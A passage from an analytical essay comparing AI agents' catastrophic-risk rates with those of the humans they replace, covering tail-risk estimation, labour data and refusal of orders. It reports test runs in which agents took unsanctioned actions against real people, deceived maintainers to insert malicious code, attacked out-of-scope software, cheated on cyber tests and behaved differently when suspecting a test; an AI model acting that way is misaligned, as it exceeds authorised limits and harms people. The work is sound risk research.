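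The largest deployments Jones and colleagues studied were at most about three orders of magnitude bigger than the tests. Commercial models answer billions of queries a day, and going from 1,000 queries to a billion is six orders of magnitude. The line is also fitted to only ten points. In the invented example, if the exponent shrank by a fifth at each step instead of a quarter, the chance for the worst of 100,000 queries would be about 1 in 12,500 instead of 1 in 2,400. The test and deployment queries also came from the same source, whereas real users find new uses for a model and attackers change their approach when one fails.

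In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) used a judge that can recognise any harmful answer, instead of testing for a single one. They gave five small open models 313 harmful requests, with no tricks to get around the models' training, and sampled 10,000 answers to each. Llama-3.1-8B's most likely response was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but at least one of its 10,000 samples was harmful for 74.0%. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%.

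A ranking of models can change in the process. Qwen2.5-7B also started at 1.6%, so a quick test would have called it and Llama-3.1-8B equally safe, but it reached 63.9% after 10,000 samples, ten points lower. (A judge that wrongly flagged just one harmless answer in 10,000 would by itself produce a figure of 63%. Olmo's much lower result suggests that the judge is more accurate than that, at least on Olmo's answers.)

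Since 10,000 samples per request is expensive, Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activity to make an unsafe version of it, sample answers from that version, and give each harmful answer less weight if the original model would rarely produce it. With k sampled answers x₁ to x_k, the estimate is

(1/k) Σ h(xᵢ) p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ),

where h is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, p is the answer's probability under the original model, and q is its probability under the unsafe version. An answer that the original is a thousand times less likely to give counts as a thousandth of a failure. This matched the brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. By contrast, 500 clean samples from the original model would give an upper bound of only 0.6%.

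Harmless rewording of a request could change the probability of a behaviour by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one wording poorly predicts how the model will behave in use. With either method, researchers also have to know which behaviour to look for. They can forecast at most a step towards a catastrophe, because the catastrophe itself isn't a piece of text that a judge can recognise.

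### Rates from recent tests of agents

The closest thing to a measured rate for agents is the share of test runs in which an agent does something it has no permission to do. The UK government's AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs in which seven models tried to break into simulated computer networks. In 10 of them, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 such actions counted, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs (3%).

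In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and deceived people to get it approved. A human maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

The conditions made such behaviour more likely than it would be in ordinary use. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task without going beyond the task's scope. OpenAI adds that the prompt named several systems as off limits but didn't explain how the agents could use the open internet. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely the behaviour is elsewhere.

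The runs weren't independent either. One agent left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used, so the ten bad runs may reflect fewer than ten separate decisions to go out of bounds. Even if the runs were independent, one failure in 35 would be compatible with a failure rate of up to about 13%. The other five models had 44 clean runs between them. Treating them as a single model gives an upper bound of roughly 7%, which isn't enough to show that any of them is safer than Sol.

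In September 2026, AISI reported tests of GPT-6 Astra in a simulation with no access to live systems. The filters were again off. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed an attack on software outside the scope of its task in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its own, and GPT-5.5 never did. Astra often asked for permission first, received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated that as approval. It still occasionally attacked after AISI rewrote the instructions to make the limits clearer. AISI considers simulation awareness the main weakness of these results, since a model may behave differently if it suspects it is in a simulation.

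OpenAI's own tests rank the two models the other way round. Astra was significantly less likely than Sol to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions in realistic workplace settings. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, by the software security company Socket, quotes OpenAI's figures for going beyond the authorised target as 48% for Sol and 0% for Astra. Sol's rate differs again in AISI's July figures on cheating in cyber tests, which cover any out-of-scope or prohibited action taken to reach the goal. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that Sol attempted to cheat in 12.6% of runs and Anthropic's Mythos Preview in 7.8%.

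| Test | What counts as a failure | GPT-5.6 Sol | Other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, live internet, filters off | Unsanctioned action against real people or organisations | 3% (1 of 35 runs) | Mythos 5: 21% (9 of 43) |
| AISI, simulation, filters off | Completed attack on out-of-scope software | 6.3% | GPT-6 Astra: 29.2%; GPT-5.5: 0% |
| AISI, cheating in cyber tests | Attempted out-of-scope or prohibited action | 12.6% | Mythos Preview: 7.8% |
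| OpenAI, as quoted by Socket | Going beyond the authorised target | 48% | GPT-6 Astra: 0% |

Sol's rate therefore runs from 3% to 48%, depending on the setting and on what the testers count, and Astra is either several times as bad as Sol or much better. The rows are consistent because each measures a different event, but none gives the model's general rate. Anyone who quotes a relative rate should state the event and conditions it applies to.

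Looking for incidents after the fact gives a much smaller number. Anthropic used Claude to review 9.2 million transcripts that an initial scan had flagged for signs of internet access. The review found the four security incidents the company already knew about and no others as severe. Most of those agents presumably had neither a reason nor an opportunity to attack anyone, so four in 9.2 million isn't a rate of misbehaviour. An average over millions of transcripts also hides how concentrated the risk was, since all four incidents came from tests built by a single partner, in which Claude had been wrongly told that it had no internet access.

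The tests in the table also mostly don't measure whether an attack would succeed against a well-defended target, and the newer models are clearly more dangerous in that respect. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a simulated company network with professional-grade defences, on which Sol failed every time. GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra took control in every run they completed, and the successor needed a median of 15.4 hours and $168. The network had no human defenders, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better start than AISI had intended. Still, greater competence raises an agent's rate even if it attempts harm no more often.

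None of these events is anywhere near a catastrophe. To use them to estimate the risk of mass deaths, we would need to know how likely an attack on software outside an agent's scope is to cause mass deaths, and the tests don't measure that.

### Finding a human to compare with

There are at least some numbers on minor failures for the AI side of r. But AISI reported no runs in which human testers faced the same challenge with the same instructions and an open internet connection, so its results don't give a relative rate even for unsanctioned acts. Perhaps very few professionals would invent false identities to finish a test, but that is only a guess.

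Insider incidents, in which employees misuse their access, are a possible substitute, but turning a count of them into a rate requires knowing how many people had access, for how long, and what share of the incidents anyone noticed. AISI could review every run to see what each agent did and often what it was considering, but employers have no such record of their staff, so a comparison would miss many human incidents and make the AI look worse than it is. Test conditions such as disabled filters would also make the AI look worse, while an agent that behaves well because it recognises a test would look better than it is. Nobody can correct for these errors without knowing how large they are.

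For catastrophes, the human record is mostly a clean one, so the 3/n bound applies to people too. Sotos counted about 180,000 people who had published repeatedly on genetic techniques. If that many people worked for ten years and none of them ended civilisation, they would have 1.8 million person-years without the event, which gives an upper bound of about 1.7 in a million per person per year. His assumption of one in a million fits this record, but so does one in a hundred million, and so does zero. (The record is also biased, because had civilisation ended, nobody might be left to count.)

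This makes it impossible to prove from track records alone that an AI agent is safer with respect to an event that humans have never caused. Showing that r is below 1 requires an upper limit on the agent's rate and a lower limit on the human's, but a clean human record only provides an upper limit, and more testing of the agent can't provide the missing lower one. An argument that the agent is safer would instead have to compare how often agents and humans take each of the steps that lead to a catastrophe.

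Humans have caused other catastrophes, including mass killings by states, so there is a lower limit on the human risk of those. But that limit is based largely on the few people who controlled an army or a police force, and we can infer little from it about an office assistant.

The comparison should be with the people whom the agent would displace, with the access they had. Suppose an agent is half as dangerous as the average person, but it takes over a job held by carefully vetted staff who are a tenth as dangerous as average. Against those staff, its relative rate is 5. A developer who compared it with the public would report 0.5 and conclude that replacing the staff lowers the risk. (The vetting can enter the calculation through r or through d, but it must not enter through both.)

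### Agents that imitate people

An AI that behaved exactly like a human would avoid the measurement problem, because its relative rate would be 1 whatever the human's rate was. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) shows how an AI could come close to this in theory. The imitator learns from a human demonstrator and can ask that person to choose an action whenever it is unsure.

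The imitator keeps a set of plausible models of the human demonstrator. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any of these models assigns to it, and asks the human for help with the remaining probability. Suppose one model gives two actions probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.7 and 0.3. The imitator takes the first action with probability 0.7 and the second with probability 0.1, and asks for help with probability 0.2. It takes an action on its own only if every plausible model gives the human some chance of taking that action.

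Cohen and colleagues prove an upper limit on an event's probability under the imitator if the event would have been unlikely with the human in charge throughout. The imitator also asks for help less often over time. In a toy example, an imitator of a travel agent chose restaurants for fussy clients who would leave if given a wrong recommendation. Over 20 trials of 32,768 steps each, it asked for help about 487 times per trial, and no client left.

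The proof assumes that the possibilities the imitator considers from the start include the demonstrator's true way of behaving, and that a human is available to answer. The upper limit can also be higher than the human's own probability, so the theorem doesn't guarantee a relative rate of exactly 1. For an event as rare as a catastrophe, the excess over the human's probability could be most of the risk, even if the total probability is low.

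Cohen and Hutter make a more informal argument about extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would let everyone die if they did. An advanced imitator should imitate humans well, and an AI that did both would be a terrible imitation, easy to tell apart from a human. Cohen and Hutter also rebut six counterarguments, most of which involve some part of the imitator taking over its behaviour for its own ends.

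In a discussion of the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, Matthew Barnett agreed with the conclusion but not the reasoning. He argued that humans have never taken total control because none has had the ability, so history doesn't show what they would do with it. He expects imitators to be safe because he doubts they will become that powerful, but he warned against relying on their weakness as a long-term guarantee of safety.

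Vasco Grilo, who had posted the paper, replied that most people don't want that kind of power. Someone who receives $10 million has little reason to take large risks to reach $10 trillion, since extra wealth brings less and less benefit. People also tend to gain power gradually, and a good imitator would do the same. There would be many imitators, too, so no single one could easily dominate the rest. Barnett was not persuaded and said he would be surprised if fewer than 10% of people would take $10 trillion without broad consent, given the ability to get and keep it.

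Barnett's distinction matters for r even if extinction is ruled out, because a catastrophe rate depends on ability as well as motives. An imitator that works faster than a person or has access to more systems has human motives but greater ability, so its relative rate can be well above 1 even if the imitation is perfect. Grilo's point about motives doesn't change this, because one of the rare people who would cause a catastrophe is enough. Psychologist Geoffrey Miller objected in the same discussion that some people actively want humanity to die out, or at least want a large share of it dead, and an AI could imitate them too.

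The argument also applies to few of the agents now on sale. Cohen and Hutter contrast imitators with systems trained by reinforcement learning, which are rewarded for succeeding at a task instead of resembling a person. They consider such systems a serious danger when they are competent long-term planners. OpenAI says it used reinforcement learning to train GPT-6 Astra, so a person's record is no guide to what Astra will do.

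Even an AI that imitated a person perfectly would differ from that person in being software. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues point out in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that an AI can be copied. A person who wants to control a country has to persuade or frighten thousands of others into helping, and their refusal is one of the main limits on what that person can do. An imitator with the same ambition and enough computing power could use copies of itself instead.

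## How many humans are replaced, and what leaves with them

A worker who loses a job to an AI agent keeps the same knowledge and motives. Whether total risk falls depends on whether the worker needed the job to cause harm. A launch officer can fire a nuclear missile only from a launch post, so an officer who leaves the post can no longer do it. A programmer who writes malicious software at home can continue after losing the day job. The displacement share d can therefore be close to 1 for the officer and close to 0 for the programmer, even though one agent has taken over one job in both cases.

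### Danger in the job and danger in the person

A human's yearly rate h can be split into two parts. Write j for the danger that exists only because of the job and m for the danger that the person carries anywhere. Then

h = j + m.

If one AI agent takes over the whole job, j disappears and m stays, so d = j/h. Since an agent lowers the total only if r is below d, an agent that replaces someone whose danger is 80% job danger must be less than 80% as dangerous as that person. If only 10% is job danger, the agent must be more than ten times as safe. (These percentages are invented.)

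Most of the danger a pilot poses comes from the job. In March 2015, the co-pilot of Germanwings Flight 9525 locked the captain out of the cockpit and flew the plane into a mountain, killing all 150 people on board. That death toll is far below the scale of a catastrophe, but his power to kill so many people clearly came from his job.

Laboratory workers are harder to classify, because the employer supplies the pathogens and equipment but workers keep their training when they leave. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at a US Army biodefence laboratory, sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001, though outside scientists have questioned the strength of the evidence. If the FBI was right, he depended on his job for the spores. Sotos, by contrast, counted molecular biologists by what they know. If knowledge is enough to make a plague, an unemployed biologist is as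 dangerous as an employed one, and replacing biologists with AI agents only adds to the risk.

The value of d also depends on the worker's next job. A biologist who moves to another laboratory poses the same kind of job danger there, so d is close to 0 for society even if it is 1 for the first employer. A dismissed worker may also have a new grievance, which would raise m.

Employers have little reason to take any of this into account. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (Banerjee and Singh, 2026) presents a theoretical model in which an organisation replaces a worker when an AI agent would cost it less, after adjusting for risks such as unreliability, legal trouble and damage to its reputation. Those are risks to the organisation itself, but most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people. An employer following this rule could therefore automate its call centre, where d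 is practically zero for catastrophes, and leave people in charge of its pathogen collection.

### Cheaper work and the rebound effect

People buy more of something when it gets cheaper. Economists call this a rebound effect when the extra use cancels some or all of the savings from a more efficient technology. In the classic example, William Stanley Jevons argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's coal consumption. Similarly, if AI makes each piece of work safer and cheaper, people can end up having more work done, and the risk from the extra work can cancel some or all of the safety gain.

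The size of the rebound depends on the elasticity of demand, ε, which is roughly the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1%. If ε is constant and the price falls by a factor of c, people buy c^ε times as much. If the harm per use also falls to a fraction r of what it was, total harm is multiplied by

r × c^ε.

Suppose the price falls tenfold and the harm per use falls to a fifth. If the elasticity of demand is 1, people buy ten times as much and total harm doubles. If it is 0.5, they buy about 3.2 times as much and total harm falls by about 37%. Total harm stays the same at an elasticity of ln 5/ln 10, or about 0.7.

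This is the same break-even condition, counted in uses instead of agents. If AI takes over all the work, each use of AI displaces 1/c^ε uses of a human. At an elasticity of 1, d is 0.1, which is less than r, at 0.2.

A favourable result can also be lost as prices keep falling, even if the AI becomes no more dangerous per use. At an elasticity of 0.5, total harm returns to its original level once the price has fallen 25-fold, and it is double that level after a 100-fold fall.

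Elasticity varies a great deal between kinds of work. Most people need one tax return a year however cheap it is, but a company might want thousands of times as much market research if it cost almost nothing. Only the demand for work that could lead to a catastrophe affects catastrophic risk. A tenfold increase in the number of agents that administer power grids or order synthetic DNA could add a lot of risk, unlike a tenfold increase in slide presentations.

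Human review can limit the rebound by keeping the work expensive. Suppose a piece of work costs $80 to write and $20 to check. If AI makes only the writing ten times cheaper, the total price falls from $100 to $28, or 3.6-fold instead of tenfold. At an elasticity of 1 and an r of 0.2, total harm falls to 0.71 times its original level. If the firm then uses AI to make the checking ten times cheaper too, total harm rises to twice its original level, even if the AI checks are as good as the human ones.

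*How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic* (2025) surveyed 132 of the company's engineers and researchers, who estimated that 27% of their work with Claude was work they would not otherwise have done. By their estimate, the remaining 73% at most replaced human work, so d per task was no higher than 0.73. The figure is self-reported and comes from the company that sells Claude. It also covers only tasks, and the respondents still had their jobs, so it is not evidence that AI displaced anyone.

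### What the employment data show

If AI agents were replacing humans on a large scale, payrolls should show it. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) analyses records from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for American employers. It follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers each month, and ranks occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could do.

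They found no widespread loss of jobs. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment rose by about 6% overall and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the more exposed occupations and rose by about 10% in the less exposed ones, so employment in the exposed group was 19% lower than if it had kept pace. Older workers showed no comparable gap. The decline was concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks, while employment was flat or rising in those where AI mostly complements workers.

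The gap arose mainly because firms hired fewer young people, with little change in how many workers left. This counts as displacement if the baseline is the staff the firms would otherwise have had. But a 22-year-old whom nobody hires as a programmer still poses any danger that comes from their own skills and motives. The experienced workers, who presumably hold most of the dangerous access, mostly kept their jobs.

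Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their findings as early indicators, not estimates of what AI caused. Some of the gap between occupations began before ChatGPT. The gap also shrinks after adjusting for education and is larger in the ADP data than in national surveys.

Even under generous assumptions, these figures give a low d. Suppose AI caused the whole two-point gap between the most exposed occupations and the average, and that the gap applied to all of the roughly 100 million American knowledge workers. AI would have eliminated about 2 million jobs. If 20 million AI agents were at work in the country (an invented number), d would be 0.1 counted in jobs. For catastrophic risk, d would be lower if most of those 2 million people kept whatever ability they had to cause a catastrophe.

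Unemployment data suggest even less displacement. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) used the Current Population Survey, the US government's monthly household survey. They expected any effect on new graduates to be easiest to see in the summer of 2026, because many graduates look for work in summer and firms were by then using AI widely. Unemployment among recent graduates did not spike compared with earlier summers, nor did it rise significantly relative to older graduates or young people without a degree. Including people who wanted a job but were not counted as unemployed made the rate nearly two percentage points higher, but this broader rate showed no significant increase either.

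Both studies can be right. A graduate who can't find a software job and works in a restaurant instead is missing from the payrolls of an exposed occupation but is not unemployed. A survey can also miss a modest effect because it includes far fewer young graduates than ADP's records do. The restaurant worker complicates estimates of the displacement share, because AI may have changed where this person works without removing them as a source of risk.

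Other evidence is mixed. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025), which also uses the Current Population Survey, found that the unemployment rate of graduates from more exposed occupations rose by 0.55 percentage points. But the number of graduates aged 30 to 49 working in those occupations increased, which suggests that people were moving in and out of jobs more often. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two national studies, from Denmark and the United States, that found no discernible effect on overall employment. It also describes research that found that demand for freelance writing and translation dropped sharply after ChatGPT came out, while demand for freelance machine-learning programmers rose by 24%.

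Firms that spend heavily on AI may even hire more people. OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder to get a job* (2026) reports on a study of more than 21,000 American firms by Ramp, a financial software company, and Revelio Labs, which analyses workforce data. At the firms that invested most in AI, entry-level headcount grew by 12% in the two years after they adopted it. AI may not have caused the hiring, since growing firms may have more money for both software and staff. Either way, these firms added agents while their entry-level workforce grew.

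### More code, with the developers still there

Software development is the best place to look for replacement, because agents do more work there than anywhere else and nearly every change leaves a record. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer told its engineers in June 2025 to double their productivity with AI within a year. The data covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests (sets of code changes submitted for approval) from January 2024 to April 2026.

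By April 2026, the average active developer was submitting 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025. The company labelled about 90% of them as written by AI, up from almost none. To separate the effect of AI from everything else that changed, He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after adopting AI with the change over the same months among developers whose AI use stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46%. The size of the effect is uncertain, because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them. Two other statistical methods gave average gains of only about 14% and 18%, neither significant at the usual 5% level.

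The company's total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold. If only a tenth of these were written without AI, the number written by humans alone fell by about two-thirds. But output per person grew only 2.09-fold, which implies that the company had nearly 50% more active developers than before. AI had taken over most of the writing, yet more people had access to the code. The displacement share counts people rather than tasks, so it was zero unless the company would otherwise have hired even more developers, which a study of one company can't show.

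Agent activity grew much faster than output. Between July 2025 and April 2026, spending on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month, while pull requests per developer rose only 1.7-fold. If the danger comes from what agents do while they work, the twenty-fold increase in spending is probably the better measure of how much exposure the company added.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) found a similar gap between activity and results among more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. The study matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active user from the same week a year earlier. The combined effect of three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work on their own, was as follows:

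| What developers produced | Increase after adopting AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | about 17-fold |
| Commits (recorded sets of changes) | 180% |
| Projects worked on | 50% |
| Releases of finished software | 30% |

They also looked at four large marketplaces for apps and browser extensions. The number of new apps rose overall, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four. The danger from faulty software depends mostly on how much people use it, so that danger may have grown little. Agents that exceed their limits while writing software pose a separate danger, which would have grown with the number of commits and lines of code.

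Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to human bottlenecks, since people still have to review changes and decide what to release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, which means that one is a poor replacement for the other. In a simple version of their model, output is

Y = (½X⁻³ + ½L⁻³)^(−1/3),

where X is the code that AI helps to produce, L is the human effort that follows, and the equal weights are invented. If X and L both start at 1, tripling X raises Y by about 24%, and even an infinite amount of code would raise it by only 26%. As long as this holds, a firm that adds agents needs to keep its people, and d stays low. It would change if AI became good enough to do the reviewing and releasing as well.

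None of these studies measures a catastrophe rate, and most of the workers in them could never have caused a catastrophe. But the studies make it hard to argue that agents have been replacing humans one for one. The displacement share could still rise without dismissals, because if firms keep hiring fewer juniors, there will eventually be fewer experienced workers, including in positions with dangerous access.

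### People who can refuse

The analysis so far has treated humans only as a source of danger, but people in an organisation can also prevent a catastrophe that someone else has set in motion, by refusing an order or reporting what they know. In August 1991, Soviet special forces declined to storm the Russian parliament building, and the attempted coup collapsed within days. In 1983, Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at a Soviet early-warning centre, judged that an alert of incoming American missiles was false and reported it as a malfunction, so his superiors never had to decide whether to respond.

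To include this, write g for the yearly rate at which an average human in the job prevents catastrophes that others would cause. Assume that all the danger these humans pose comes from the job. If AI agents then replace them one for one and obey every order, the total risk falls only if

r < 1 − g/h.

If g is larger than h, even an agent that would never cause a catastrophe on its own initiative raises the total risk, because the people it replaced prevented more danger than they caused. If the agent also refuses dangerous orders, and so prevents catastrophes at rate g′, the condition becomes r < 1 − (g − g′)/h.

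Suppose 1,000 officers each have a one-in-a-million chance per year of causing a catastrophe without orders. Their commander has a 0.5% chance per year of ordering one, and the officers would block that order 60% of the time. The table shows the effect of replacing all the officers with AI agents that are ten times less likely to cause a catastrophe without orders. The numbers are invented.

| Who carries out orders | Catastrophe without orders | Catastrophe on the commander's orders | Sum per year |
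|---|---|---|---|
| Human officers, who block 60% of such orders | 0.10% | 0.20% | 0.30% |
| AI agents that always obey | 0.01% | 0.50% | 0.51% |
| AI agents that block 60% | 0.01% | 0.20% | 0.21% |
| AI agents that block 90% | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.06% |

The agents that always obey raise total risk by 70%, even though each is ten times safer than an officer when tested alone and no officers remain. Testing whether an agent misbehaves on its own would not distinguish the three kinds of agent.

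*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how governments depend on the people who carry out their orders. Even a totalitarian state needs humans to staff its police, intelligence services and army. If it does too much harm to the part of the population it recruits from, its staff may overthrow it or stand aside while others do. Individual officers can also refuse particular orders, and officials use discretion in applying the law. AI agents could take over much of this work and make the state better at surveillance and at stopping protests before they grow.

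*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, is about the danger of a small group taking power this way. AI could replace the many helpers that a coup would otherwise need. A head of state could deploy military and government AI systems that are loyal to him personally. A developer could give a system secret loyalties that tests fail to detect, so that it appears to serve its institution until the coup. A few people at a leading AI company or in a government could also keep the most capable systems to themselves, which would give them help with strategy and cyberattacks that nobody else could match.

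Developers can train AI agents to refuse to help with a coup, and an agent that reliably refused could be a better safeguard than a soldier, because nobody can threaten its family. Davidson and colleagues recommend such training, along with audits for secret loyalties and wider sharing of access to powerful systems. But whoever controls a model can usually retrain it, and a general who controls the training of an army's AI may need only a few engineers to do so.

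Record-keeping could also be an advantage of AI agents over human staff. A human conspiracy depends on conversations that nobody writes down, whereas an organisation can log everything its AI agents do. AISI could reconstruct what its test agents had done in every run. But a log protects people only if someone independent of the plotters can read it, and replacing human staff removes many of the people who might have noticed and reported the plot.

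It is also easy to overestimate how often humans refuse orders. The people who made up Stalin's security apparatus carried out his on an enormous scale. People can be killed for refusing, and a ruler can promote those who obey. If humans would block only 5% of catastrophic orders in the example above, the total risk with human officers would be about 0.58%, and replacing them with agents that always obey would lower it slightly.

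Replacement also removes dangers that come from subordinates. The Germanwings co-pilot acted against his employer's wishes, as does an official who sells secrets or an officer who plans a mutiny. Kulveit and colleagues write that controllable AI systems would appeal to a state partly because they would not take bribes, build their own power bases or challenge authority out of personal conviction. Such an agent would never join a mutiny, but it also would not have refused to storm the parliament in 1991. Replacing people with such agents shifts the danger from subordinates to the few people who give the orders and to anyone who can alter the agents.

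Whether replacing a human with a safer agent raises or lowers total risk therefore depends on the job. Someone who works alone in a laboratory with stored pathogens has few orders to refuse, so a safer agent would probably be an improvement. A launch officer could do great harm, but could also prevent great harm by refusing an order, and no one has measured how often either happens.

Human checks can also weaken when nobody is replaced. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, the number of reviewers grew by half while the number of pull requests tripled. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. In total, roughly nine times as many changes went through without any human review. Developers did not later reverse a larger share of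 changes, but that share mostly reflects ordinary bugs and would reveal little about a rare, deliberate attempt to insert something dangerous.

### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues mainly worry about a slower process, in which humanity loses control without any coup or rogue AI. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because they can't function without people. Voting and consumer choice are visible forms of influence, but this dependence on human work may matter more. For over a century, about 60% of US economic output has gone to workers, which gives them money to spend and gives firms a reason to make what they want. States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and this has encouraged them to provide education and extend political rights.

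If AI does the work instead, these incentives weaken. The political effect may resemble that in states that live mainly on oil revenue, which depend less on their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them. People might stay rich at first while losing influence. Later they might be unable to afford land and energy that AI-run businesses could use more profitably. Competition would drive this, since firms and countries that kept humans in charge would fall behind those that did not.

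This danger doesn't appear in the sum of the agents' rates. Every agent could do exactly what its user wants and have a rate of zero, and humanity could still end up permanently powerless. The danger also grows with displacement, whereas in the simple formula a higher d always lowers the total risk because fewer humans remain a source of danger. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, a d close to 1 across the whole economy would remove the dependence on people that has protected them.

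One objection is that people would notice and use their governments to stop it, for example by taxing AI companies and sharing out the money. Kulveit and colleagues reply that this would only move the problem. Citizens would then depend on the state for their income while the state no longer depended on them for taxes, so they would have to rely on the state to keep looking after them when its main reason to do so had gone.

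The comparison with oil states is not conclusive. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one since, so strong institutions can survive when a government depends less on taxpayers. But Norway still needs Norwegians to run its ministries, its army and most of its economy, and full automation would also remove that need.

People who own AI agents could also use them to defend their interests, for instance to follow legislation too complex to read or to organise other voters. That would help only if the agents were loyal to their users and ordinary people could afford agents comparable to those of governments and large companies. Kulveit and colleagues think that making each system follow its designers' intentions is not enough, because competition would still reward those who hand over more control.

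Employment data so far show little sign that the process has begun. Total employment in ADP's sample was still growing in mid-2026, and the software company had more developers than before it adopted AI. While d stays this low, added agents increase the sum of individual risks, but most of the economy's dependence on people remains.

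## Users who had no assistant before

Presumably few of the 1.2 billion people who use ChatGPT each week have ever had a human assistant. For the rest, an AI assistant doesn't replace anyone, so showing that it is safer than a human assistant doesn't show that it lowers the total risk. Whether it does depends on how dangerous the same person would be without it, acting alone or with a search engine.

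Write u₀ for the yearly rate at which a person causes catastrophes alone, and u₁ for the rate at which that person and an AI assistant cause them together. Giving assistants to N new users changes the sum of the rates by

N(u₁ − u₀).

This expression has no term for a human assistant. The person and the AI assistant count as one unit, as in Sotos's model, so no event is counted twice. The change can also be negative. If an assistant talks its user out of a dangerous mistake, u₁ is smaller than u₀, and adding agents lowers the total even though they replace no one.

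### A worked example with new users

Suppose a million people have human assistants and a hundred million have none. Everyone then gets an AI assistant. The numbers in the table are invented.

| Group | Incidents a year before | Incidents a year with AI | Rate per million people before | Rate per million people with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million people with human assistants | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
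| 100 million people with no assistant | 1 | 5 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Everyone | 2 | 5.5 | 0.02 | 0.054 |

Every AI assistant here is safer than every human one. Even the more dangerous group of AI users causes 0.5 incidents per million people, compared with 1 for people who had human assistants. The developer could truthfully advertise that its average user causes one-eighteenth as many incidents as a person with a human assistant. But total incidents rise from 2 a year to 5.5.

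A developer who used the human assistant as the baseline for everyone would mistake a small increase in incidents for a large decrease. A hundred million people with human assistants would cause 100 incidents a year, and with the AI they would cause 5, so the AI would seem to prevent 95. But these people never had human assistants and were causing only 1 incident a year, so the AI adds 4.

The AI prevents half an incident a year in the smaller group. Each new user could therefore have become up to 50% more dangerous with AI, bringing the new users' incidents to 1.5 a year, without raising the total above 2. In the example, they become five times as dangerous.

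### Alone or with a search engine

Whether an assistant seems to have any effect can depend on whether its users are compared with people who looked nothing up or with people who used a search engine. In *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, the blogger benmtappin describes two experiments on crime rates and vaccine safety. People who explored the subject with ChatGPT ended up with more accurate beliefs than people who looked nothing up, but researchers couldn't distinguish their accuracy from that of people who had searched the internet. Chatbots did better than expert-written material in some of the studies the post cites and worse in others.

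For advice, the search engine is usually the right baseline, since almost anyone who can open a chatbot can also search the web. For work that an agent carries out itself, the fair comparison is with what the person could have done by hand, since a search engine is a poor substitute. benmtappin adds that mass adoption can change the alternatives too, because the friend someone would once have called for help may be busy talking to a chatbot.

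### What an assistant changes for its user

Most people who might want to do great harm lack the skill. In the simplified version of Sandberg and Nelson's chain of steps, someone with a 50% chance of completing each of ten steps succeeds about once in 1,000 attempts. If an assistant raises the chance at each step to 60%, the person becomes about six times as likely to succeed. But if the person can't do one of the steps and the assistant can't help with it, the chance of success stays at zero however much the other nine improve.

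An assistant also saves time. A 2,000-hour project would take someone with ten free hours a week almost four years, long enough to lose interest, run out of money or attract attention. If the assistant did nine-tenths of the work, the same person would finish in 20 weeks.

It also saves money. Two hundred hours of a specialist's time at $100 an hour cost $20,000, while OpenAI includes its dots agents in a $20-a-month plan.

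Finally, the user no longer has to recruit as many people. A person who needs five helpers must find five who neither refuse nor go to the police. If each has a 70% chance of going along with the plan, all five do so only 17% of the time. If AI assistants that never refuse replace four of them, the chance rises to 70%. Some people never ask for help because they fear being reported, and an assistant that can't report them removes that fear.

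The numbers in these examples are invented. Each saving also helps people with harmless projects. An assistant can also make a careless person safer, for example by warning them not to mix two cleaning products, so for ordinary accidents u₁ could well be lower than u₀.

### Asking a machine to cheat

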